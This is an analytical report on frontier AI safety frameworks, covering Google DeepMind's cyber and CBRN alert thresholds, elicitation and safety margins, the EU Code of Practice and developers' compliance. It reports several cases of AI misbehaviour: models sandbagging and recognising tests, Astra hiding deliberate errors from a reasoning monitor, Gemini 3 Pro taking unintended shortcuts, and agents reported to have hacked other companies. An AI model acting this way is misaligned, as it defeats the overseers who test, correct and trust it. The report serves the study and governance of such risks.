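Version 3.1 introduced a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of the two TCLs covers CBRN, and a model reaches it if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of such harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to use what it learns about its own setting.

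A model that reaches the CBRN level needs safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before external release, but not a safety case. This moves some obligations to a lower level of harm. Google DeepMind (2025) says the framework aims to address risks in proportion to their severity.

The stealth level has almost the same definition as an earlier exploratory CCL, which Google had not tied to any explicit rule for accepting risk. A model that reaches the level now needs periodic risk assessments that also cover high-risk uses inside Google. A model qualifies if, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control, so the definition works like a rule-out standard.

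The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that this definition is vague and that it is unclear which tests would show whether a model meets it. It also points out that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far TCLs lie below CCLs, which weakens the claim that TCLs prompt earlier action. Google has set no TCL for cyberattacks, where its models have reached alerts most often, and alert thresholds apply only to CCLs.

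### Gemini 3 Pro and the cyber alert

The best-documented alert is for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers. To estimate how far a model could reduce those costs, it used 50 hacking challenges as a proxy. The challenges tested separate skills, and 12 were at the hardest level.

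The model could run commands and code, search the web and revise its plans. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a challenge counted as solved if one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts. Google still counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

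This put the model above the alert threshold. Google then tested the model on 13 new challenges, each simulating a complete attack in which it had to find a way in, explore the network and break into further systems. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded from these preliminary results that the model had not reached the CCL. It released the model and kept its cyber safeguards in place.

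Bad luck is unlikely to explain the model's score of zero. With only ten attempts at each of the 13 challenges and a 3% chance of success per attempt, the model would have had a 98% chance of completing at least one (1 − 0.97¹³⁰). Poor elicitation is harder to rule out, because a weakness in the scaffold could have made every attempt fail. AISI found that models kept getting further through multi-step attacks as their token budgets grew.

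A score of zero for complete attacks also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding, because a model that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first. The alert and the follow-up used different sets of challenges, so there is no common scale for measuring the distance between them.

It is unclear where Google set the alert threshold. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached a cyber alert, which would put the threshold at 6 hard challenges or fewer if that alert used the same measure. But it also says that the rise from 6 to 11 challenges solved took Gemini 3 Pro above the threshold, which suggests a threshold between 7 and 11. Google may have moved the alert when it revised the framework in September.

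### The CBRN alert

Google revised its CBRN assessment at the same time. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card dates from August 2025, reached the CBRN alert, and Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the CCL. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not. Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a DNA cloning test and did not differ significantly from it on a virology troubleshooting test.

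Google attributes the different outcome to a revised framework that is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". This is a reasonable aim, given the limits of written tests. When experts tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro, its answers mostly saved time and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. But under the revised framework, a model with a better score on one relevant test no longer set off the alert. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place anyway, which limited the harm a mistake could do.

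The alert returned with Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), some experts obtained accurate, usable information on every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google still ruled out the CCL "with reasonable confidence", because average scores were modest and the model gave some details only when an expert steered it.

Whether that argument works depends on the attacker. The CCL concerns actors with low to medium resources, who may not know what to ask. But if the best experts can get the information, the model is capable of providing it, and the remaining protection is that most attackers lack the experts' skill. That protection would shrink if someone published the right prompts or used another model to steer the model.

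Google also ruled out the lower CBRN level for this model, so a model can reach the alert for severe harm without reaching the TCL for significant harm. This is possible because an alert is a warning about what may happen soon, while a TCL is a finding about the present. In this case, though, the TCL did not lead to action earlier than the alert had.

### Whether the alert comes early enough

An alert can fail without anyone noticing if it is set too close to the CCL. For a model that scores just below the alert, the distance up to the CCL has to exceed the total allowance for error and later gains. In the opening section's worked example, the allowance was 20 points and the threshold was 60%, so the alert had to be at 40% or lower. An alert at 50% would have missed the model that scored 42%, although its adjusted score was 62%, while an alert at 40% would have caught it.

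Google's definition of an alert mentions only gains before the next assessment. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes a separate safety margin for the limits of Google's threat modelling and tests, which Google applies when it decides whether a model may have reached a CCL. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the CCL, it applies safeguards as though the model had. In principle, this second margin could cover under-elicitation and leave the alert to cover later progress. But Google does not publish the size of either margin, so outsiders cannot check whether the two together are large enough.

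More frequent testing reduces only the part of the margin that covers capability growth between tests. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, the same month as its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the new model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.2 in one month, compared with 3.2 in six. Testing sooner does not reduce the gap between measured and actual capability that weak elicitation leaves.

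A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could also fail to trigger the alert. In the Gemini 3.7 Flash model card, Google DeepMind reports that the model can correctly tell when it is being tested, though it can't get around the test's restrictions. Google DeepMind also acknowledges there that manipulation tests may under-elicit the model's abilities, and cites this as a reason to keep improving safeguards. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google made test awareness and sandbagging a separate part of its CBRN assessment.

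Google's approach has a practical advantage because an alert is much less consequential than a finding that a model has reached a CCL. Google therefore has less reason to avoid alerts and can tolerate some false alarms. It also publishes the alerts, so outsiders learn more than they would from a statement that a model has passed.

The cyber alert, however, may no longer provide much useful information. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 2025, as did Gemini 3 Pro that November, and ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro did too. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed in August 2026. Once every new model reaches the alert, Google has to rely on harder tests and expert judgement to tell when a model is approaching the CCL. A second alert, based on how many stages of the simulated attacks a model can complete, would restore some warning. If Google published where this alert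 was set, outsiders could also see how much room was left before the CCL.

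## The EU Code of Practice: a required safety margin and state-of-the-art elicitation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide how much margin to leave below a threshold, and none of them now publishes the figure. All three have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation but sets no minimum size. Signatories must explain their margin to a regulator.

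### The law behind the Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets stricter rules for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning frontier models that could cause large-scale harm. Providers, the companies that put these models on the market, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks. Article 55 does not mention elicitation or safety margins.

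Those details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way.

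The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign still have to meet Article 55, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses their alternative methods. The Commission lists 21 full signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

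The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Enforcement for models already on the market starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and ask for corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

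The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

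*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. The companies might discuss safety margins in their answers, but none of the reported questions is directly about them.

Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months. They invited comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March and published the final text on 10 July. The third draft divided the safety rules into 16 commitments. The final safety chapter has ten and puts the detailed testing rules in an appendix. These rules still apply in full because one of the ten commitments requires providers to follow them.

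### A margin for the whole risk decision

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires providers to define systemic risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also take account of a model's tendencies or of risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

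Some developers' own policies would not meet these conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above the one Astra has reached, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold at all. Both companies therefore have to cover these points in their separate compliance documents.

The Code of Practice requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and take account of three sources of error: the model's capabilities may improve after the test, the assessment may be wrong (for example, because of under-elicitation), and the safeguards may fail because people get round them or switch them off.

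The opening section's worked example allowed for the first two but not for failing safeguards, because it measured only the distance between a score and a capability threshold. The Code's margin applies to the whole decision about risk. If a model has already crossed a tier and the provider relies on filters to make it safe, the margin must allow for the filters working less well than in testing.

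The provider must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Suppose it allowed 7 points for later gains on its last model, and outsiders then improved that model's score by 12 points. It would struggle to justify 7 points again. Providers could use the later check on margins that METR recommended to measure this past accuracy.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Doubt therefore counts against the model, as it did under Anthropic's rule-out standard. But instead of ruling out a capability, the provider can assume that the model has it, add safeguards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If that argument fails, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. It must also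 act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

Some developers' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them change their approach if a rival releases a capable but potentially unsafe model, even though the safety margin does not have to reflect competitors' behaviour. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed these clauses in July 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office stressed that providers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

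### How hard testers must try

Even with a wide safety margin, Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. Its examples include more computing time, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". So a provider can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. After AISI's results with larger token budgets, for example, a provider would find it hard to describe a 2.5-million-token limit as state of the art for difficult cyber tasks, even if the whole industry used it.

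It may be hard to agree on which methods are state of the art, especially if the best ones are private. The Code requires providers to record why they chose a particular method and to show that record to the AI Office on request. It also allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot establish an upper bound on capability, a low score alone would rarely be enough to rule one out.

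Whatever techniques they choose, testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the provider's risk scenarios. Their tests must also match the model's expected use, including the scaffolding and tools. If the provider knows that other companies have built similar models into their products, it must test comparable uses unless it can exclude them for its own model.

The Code's requirement to match misuse actors is stricter than Anthropic's second policy, which required only enough resources to estimate what realistic attackers could do. But the provider writes the scenarios that define the attackers, and testers need far fewer resources to match a lone amateur than an organised criminal group. If the scenario involves a state, testers may be unable to match its resources, and the provider would have to account for the difference in its safety margin.

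The Code's security rules describe a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, but the Code has no similar description for elicitation. If the AI Office applied the same description to elicitation, testers would know much better what resources they had to match. A tenth of that group's maximum budget would pay for at least 10,000 attempts at the average cost of AISI's 50-million-token runs.

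Loss of control may not involve a misuse actor whose elicitation efforts testers can match. In that case, testers have to rely on the general duty to minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, and on tests that resemble the model's expected use.

#### Time, access and repeated runs

Testers need time and access to apply elicitation techniques well. Under Appendix 3.4, they must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal workings, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They also need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that make scores too low.

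The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. This is about as long as METR expected a small team to need for its elicitation protocol. The figure is not a minimum, but a provider that gave its testers only three days would be expected to justify it.

The Code's general requirement for rigorous evaluations covers sampling error. Samwald and colleagues suggest using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance, and repeating tests with stronger and weaker prompts. But the Code, like Anthropic's second policy, doesn't set a confidence level.

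Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too. If a provider can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, it may go ahead without them, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account. In the worked example, the provider might raise its allowance for under-elicitation from 8 points to 10, increasing the adjusted score from 62% to 64%.

These standards apply to full risk assessments. Between full assessments, the Code requires only "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points the provider chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute. These tests do not have to meet the appendix's standards, but their results help decide whether a full assessment is necessary. A test with poor elicitation could therefore miss an improvement that should have led to a full assessment. This matters most for models in development and those already on the market, since a new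 model cannot be released without a full assessment.

### Forecasts for new models and allowances for existing ones

Measure 1.1 of the Code requires a provider to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The provider can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a provider's best model has reached the second of three cyber tiers. The provider might estimate a 50% chance of having a third-tier model by June and a 90% chance by December. That forecast would help it prepare safeguards in time, which OpenAI failed to do for Astra. But it would not show whether the existing model could reach the third tier if someone gave it ten times as many tokens.

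Providers may base their estimates partly on aggregate forecasts made with other companies, which the Signatory Taskforce discussed in March 2026. A shared forecast can draw on more evidence than any one company has, but it is less useful to the leading company, which most needs early warning. If the combined forecast gives 2028 as the most likely date for a capability, the leading company may well have it in 2027.

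Other provisions cover later gains from a model that the provider has already tested.

| Provision | Which gains it covers | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | The provider's future models | Estimate when one will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
| Measure 4.1 | Any improvement after the assessment | Allow for it in the safety margin |
| Measure 7.2 | Any foreseeable change that would undermine the case for release | List the conditions in advance |
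| Measure 7.3 | The provider's own plans for the model over the next six months | Describe the techniques and how future versions may differ |
| Measure 7.6 | Material changes, including those from post-training, tools or more computing time | Update the report on the model |

None of these provisions requires a provider to forecast what outsiders will be able to get from the tested model by a given date. Measure 4.1 comes closest, because a provider can't sensibly allow for later gains without some idea of their size. But the provider can choose both the method and the period, whereas Anthropic's second policy had fixed the period.

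The conditions in Measure 7.2 could partly make up for this. A provider might state that its case for release would no longer hold if any public scaffold raised the model's score on a cyber test above 55%. The provider would not need to predict when that would happen, but it would have to update its report if a scaffold did pass that score.

### When a provider must look again

A provider must update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give several examples, including a serious incident, new uses of the model, and further training or more computing time that materially changes its capabilities. A material improvement in evaluation methods also counts. If another laboratory publishes a much better way to elicit cyber capabilities, a provider may have to reconsider a model it has not changed.

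If the provider changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. If others make the change, the provider must complete the assessment within "a reasonable amount of time". Outsiders can start using a new scaffold on the day it appears, so the safety margin has to cover the period until the provider finishes its reassessment.

Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or computing power have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. It is unclear whether the first exemption applies when the weights stay the same but people learn to get better performance from them, for instance with larger token budgets. Such a model should probably not be exempt, because the Code requires providers to interpret its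 terms in light of their purpose.

An older model can fall outside the six-monthly requirement once its provider releases a better one, even if people still use the older model. The provider then has to notice any changes for itself. The Code requires it to monitor its models after release through methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and checks of public forums and software repositories. It must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators could discover a technique that the provider's testers missed.

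Monitoring is less useful for a model whose weights are public, because the provider can't recall it. The safety margin at release therefore has to cover far more than six months.

### The exemption for similar models

A provider can skip independent external testing of a new model for a systemic risk if the model is similar to, or safer than, one the provider already considers safe. If this exemption covers all the model's systemic risks, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates.

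To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible error or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk. The models must also have no known differences that could materially increase the risk. Appendix 2.2 requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information.

Under-elicitation can distort the comparison even when testers treat both models the same way. Suppose the reference model scores 50% with a small token budget and the new model scores 48%. With a larger budget, the reference model scores 56% and the new model scores 63%, so the new model looks safer only in the small-budget test. This is realistic because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. Here the new model gained 9 points more than the reference model, so a provider that saw only the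 small-budget scores would have needed a margin of at least 9 points. With that margin, it should have exempted the new model only if it scored 41% or lower.

The Code offers some protection, because providers must run these benchmarks under the same measure that requires state-of-the-art elicitation. The reference model may be a weaker point, because it may never have been fully assessed under the Code. Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as one, provided its maker knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

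### What the AI Office gets to see

Before releasing a model, a provider must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the provider has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including "details of the safety margins incorporated". The provider must also explain how testers elicited the model's capabilities, what access and resources they had, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when the model is fully elicited. OpenAI and Google therefore have to explain their unpublished margins to the AI Office.

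The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can reveal basic faults. If refusals spoiled 30% of the runs, five samples would have an 83% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). If refusals spoiled only 5%, the chance would be 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need them to find rarer problems.

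If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification and the margin, but it can omit the test results and the account of how testers elicited the model. The AI Office could therefore have a stated margin but little of the evidence for it for up to three weeks, while the model is already on the market.

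The public will usually see less, because providers need to publish only summaries, and only when these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Providers may also remove sensitive commercial information. A summary could satisfy the Code without including the size of the margin.

### Whether an "appropriate" margin is enforceable

One objection is that the AI Office can't enforce a margin that has neither a number nor a prescribed method, because any provider can call its own margin appropriate. GovAI similarly argues that the rules on biological risk give providers considerable discretion, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make evaluations hard to compare. If one provider reports a margin of 10 points and another reports "moderate confidence", the AI Office can't easily tell which has been more careful.

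*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the problem lies in providers' choices as well as in numbers. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code already does part of this by requiring providers to record their "key decisions" and show them to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to know what to request, and the public doesn't see what providers hand over.

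The reply is that the AI Office does not need a number to review a justification. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a provider can't justify a margin merely by showing that it is convenient or common. European lawyers are also used to terms like this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another open-ended part of the Code, on who within a company is responsible for risk, by examining the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules. The result is a detailed checklist, and the same method could produce one for safety margins.

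How well this works depends on what is wrong with the margin. The model in the worked example scored 42% against a threshold of 60%. If its provider adds 7 points for missed elicitation and 3 for sampling error, the adjusted score is 52% and the model passes. But the provider has allowed nothing for later gains, which Measure 4.1 mentions, so the AI Office could reject its reasoning without running any tests.

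Suppose the provider instead allows 8 points for elicitation, 5 for sampling error and only 2 for later gains. The adjusted score is 57%, so the model still passes, and no category is missing. The AI Office would have to show that 2 points are too few. It could if the provider's own results showed the score rising by 13 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, 2 points would cover only a 1.4-fold increase in tokens, which falling prices could soon make affordable. If the report contained no such results, the AI Office could test the model at several token budgets itself.

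If the provider had allowed 4 points instead, the adjusted score would be 59%. The AI Office might think that 6 points were necessary, which would put the model over the threshold, but that would be a disagreement about a forecast, and the provider could probably defend its figure. So the AI Office can enforce the requirement when a margin is missing or careless, but much less easily when it is slightly too narrow.

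The AI Office also has limited capacity to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Each frontier model comes with assessments of at least four risks. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, says that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and calls for more capacity to verify them. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

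The experiments on token budgets suggest that a fixed margin would often be wrong, although it would be easier to enforce. The AI Office would do better to specify the evidence that must support a margin, such as scores at several token budgets and a record of how much each round of elicitation added. It could do this without rewriting the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance the Office issues on the Act.

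The AI Office may also find it easier to judge a safety margin in hindsight. Providers must keep their descriptions of evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would set a five-year time limit for fines, which certain investigative steps could restart, up to a maximum of ten years. If outsiders elicited a dangerous capability from a model a year after release, investigators could compare their methods and gains with the methods the provider had tried and the gains it had allowed for. The provider might be excused if the outsiders used a surprising new technique, but it would find it much harder to explain why it had not accounted for a scaffold that was already public when it tested the model.

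## How developers have applied the Code's requirements

Since the Code came into force, OpenAI has promised "appropriate safety margins" in a public document written partly to comply with the Code. OpenAI doesn't say how large these margins are, but developers send the AI Office more than they publish, so unpublished figures may exist.

### Who has signed

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

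Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and that some measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and EU rules on 28 May 2026. For EU purposes, it is the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires.

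OpenAI promises to apply safety margins when it compares a model with a risk tier, and again when it decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. This matches the Code, whose margin covers the whole decision. The only example of a margin OpenAI gives is treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

That practice is useful, but unlike a fixed margin, it applies only when someone has doubts. OpenAI also describes it as something it has done, without committing to do it again.

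OpenAI repeats that one round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" but doesn't list elicitation techniques or commit to matching the elicitation abilities of misuse actors, which the Code requires. Its Preparedness Framework is more specific about elicitation.

OpenAI also states that some automated tests can help rule out a threshold, although passing them doesn't prove that a model has reached it. Ruling out a threshold this way is in some tension with the lower-bound principle, because if a score is a lower bound, a model that fails might pass with a better scaffold or more tokens. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers elicited that capability well.

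#### Tiers and forecasts

OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The top cyber tier has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met in September 2026, so Astra has presumably reached that tier too. The Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, but OpenAI's May document has no fourth cyber tier. OpenAI may have added one in the version it gives the AI Office.

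Without a higher tier, OpenAI has nothing to forecast for cyberattacks. The public document contains no timeline estimates for the other risks either.

OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for this risk too. A developer can't set a margin below a threshold it hasn't defined. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which are hard to simulate.

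A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if it does the work of a human expert on complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra hid most of its deliberate errors from such a monitor when OpenAI told it to, but that one test doesn't put it in the second tier. A model in that tier could hide its abilities during the tests used to place it, and a margin of a few points might not account for that.

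#### When OpenAI looks again

OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It sees no need for an update if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exemption is narrower, because the model's tendencies and its access to tools and computing power must also be unchanged.

If OpenAI gave an existing model ten times as many tokens per task, that change in access would be enough to end the exemption under the Code. Under OpenAI's wording, someone would first have to decide that the extra tokens had materially changed the model's capabilities, which is hard to know without retesting the model.

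### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes it as the company's document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". According to the newsletter frontierrisk, the other requirements include the EU Code.

The compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks, which the Responsible Scaling Policy lacks. It also covers CBRN threats, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list harmful manipulation among the risks, and it doesn't explain how the framework handles elicitation or safety margins.

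Anthropic now describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and accepts that it may differ from what the law requires. So when Anthropic removed the elicitation criteria from the policy in February 2026, its duty under the Code to use state-of-the-art elicitation did not change. But the public lost a fairly precise statement of how hard the company would try to elicit its models' capabilities.

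Google appears to use its Frontier Safety Framework both as its own safety policy and to comply with the Code. Written by someone who works at GovAI, frontierrisk tentatively welcomes this because it sees no need for separate compliance documents. Version 3.1 of the framework doesn't mention the Code, but its list of factors for judging the remaining risk closely resembles the Code's rule on margins. The list includes capability improvements after the assessment and the chance that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards.

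Google says only that its assessment "could" take these factors into account, and it carries out this assessment only for models that reach a Tracked or Critical Capability Level. It considers models below those levels acceptable because they should lack the capabilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. Under-elicitation matters most for these models, since a low score may be the only reason they appear to be below the levels. The alert threshold is the only margin that version 3.1 provides for them.

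### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Meta

Microsoft's published policy, as quoted by METR, has some of the most detailed wording on elicitation. Testers may fine-tune the model on the capability in question, optimise its prompts, connect it to tools or have several agents work together. They should then extrapolate to the resources of the actors in Microsoft's threat models. Like Anthropic's second policy, this does not require testers to match those actors.

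Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of its models' dangerous capabilities. This is a good aim, but if Barnett and Thiergart are right, no test can establish those bounds. Amazon also promises to retest released models before major updates, but this would not catch improvements that outsiders make to a model Amazon has not updated.

xAI does publish numbers, but they measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Under its August 2025 framework, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A model that knew how to make a biological weapon could meet both limits by refusing to explain it. The Code requires tiers based on capabilities, so these limits would not be enough by themselves.

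The limit on restricted questions is also less strict than it looks. If a model answered 5% of them at random, someone who asked 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Mistral has signed the Code but was not among the twelve companies whose published policies METR reviewed in December 2025.

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, says more about elicitation than xAI does. Its July 2025 framework commits it to testing a version of the model that accounts for the tools and scaffolding a particular attacker might use. Meta also withholds a model that would significantly help with a catastrophic attack, even if the model would not make the attack possible. This creates an unquantified margin below the "critical" threshold at which Meta would stop development.

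### Two comparisons of developers

METR and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, have both compared developers' commitments or practices. METR checked the twelve published policies for nine elements, which did not include safety margins. Seven policies included a commitment to full elicitation, the lowest count for any element, while all twelve covered safeguards for released models.

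The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) examines what eight developers had disclosed about testing one model each. It compares those disclosures with Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which covers elicitation.

| Developer | Safety chapter | Policy commits to elicitation (METR) | Techniques disclosed for one model (Future of Life Institute) |
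|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Claude Sonnet 4.5: flexible token limits, repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompts revised after failures, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | GPT-5: repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompting, helpful-only versions |
| Google | Signed | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Pro: repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompting |
| Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Not covered |
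| Amazon | Signed | Yes | Not covered |
| Mistral | Signed | Not covered | Not covered |
| xAI | Signed | No | Grok 4: none mentioned |
| Meta | Declined | Yes | Llama 4: none mentioned |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | Not on the list | Not covered | R1, Qwen3-Max and GLM-4.6: none mentioned |

Meta and the Abu Dhabi company G42 promised thorough elicitation without signing the Code. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, but its policy doesn't make that promise. Cohere also signed the Code without making the promise, although the safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models and may not cover Cohere.

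Meta's row shows that a promise doesn't guarantee disclosure either. Meta may have used techniques it did not report. Meta released Llama 4 and DeepSeek released R1 before the Code existed, so the comparison is better evidence of what developers disclosed than of whether they complied.

Even where developers disclosed a technique, the effort behind it varied. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at cyber challenges. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 39% chance in 50. Google later allowed Gemini 3 Pro up to 200 attempts, which would raise the chance to 87%.

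Some of the results are also out of date. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with one that has no elicitation standard. If the other policies were unchanged, the same count today would be six out of twelve, unless METR also counted Anthropic's compliance framework. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI had not specified which GPT-5 tests used each technique, but for Astra, OpenAI has since named three biology tests that it repeated with a helpful-only model.

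A companion comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), describes the risk thresholds of five developers but no safety margin for any of them. It found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, and no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to specific tests. Without such a mapping, even a published margin would be hard to interpret, because nobody outside the company would know which score it applied to.

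### What a fuller answer could look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can copy and fill in. METR based it mainly on the Code and extended it in November 2025 to cover SB 53. METR does not consider the template to be state of the art or claim that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

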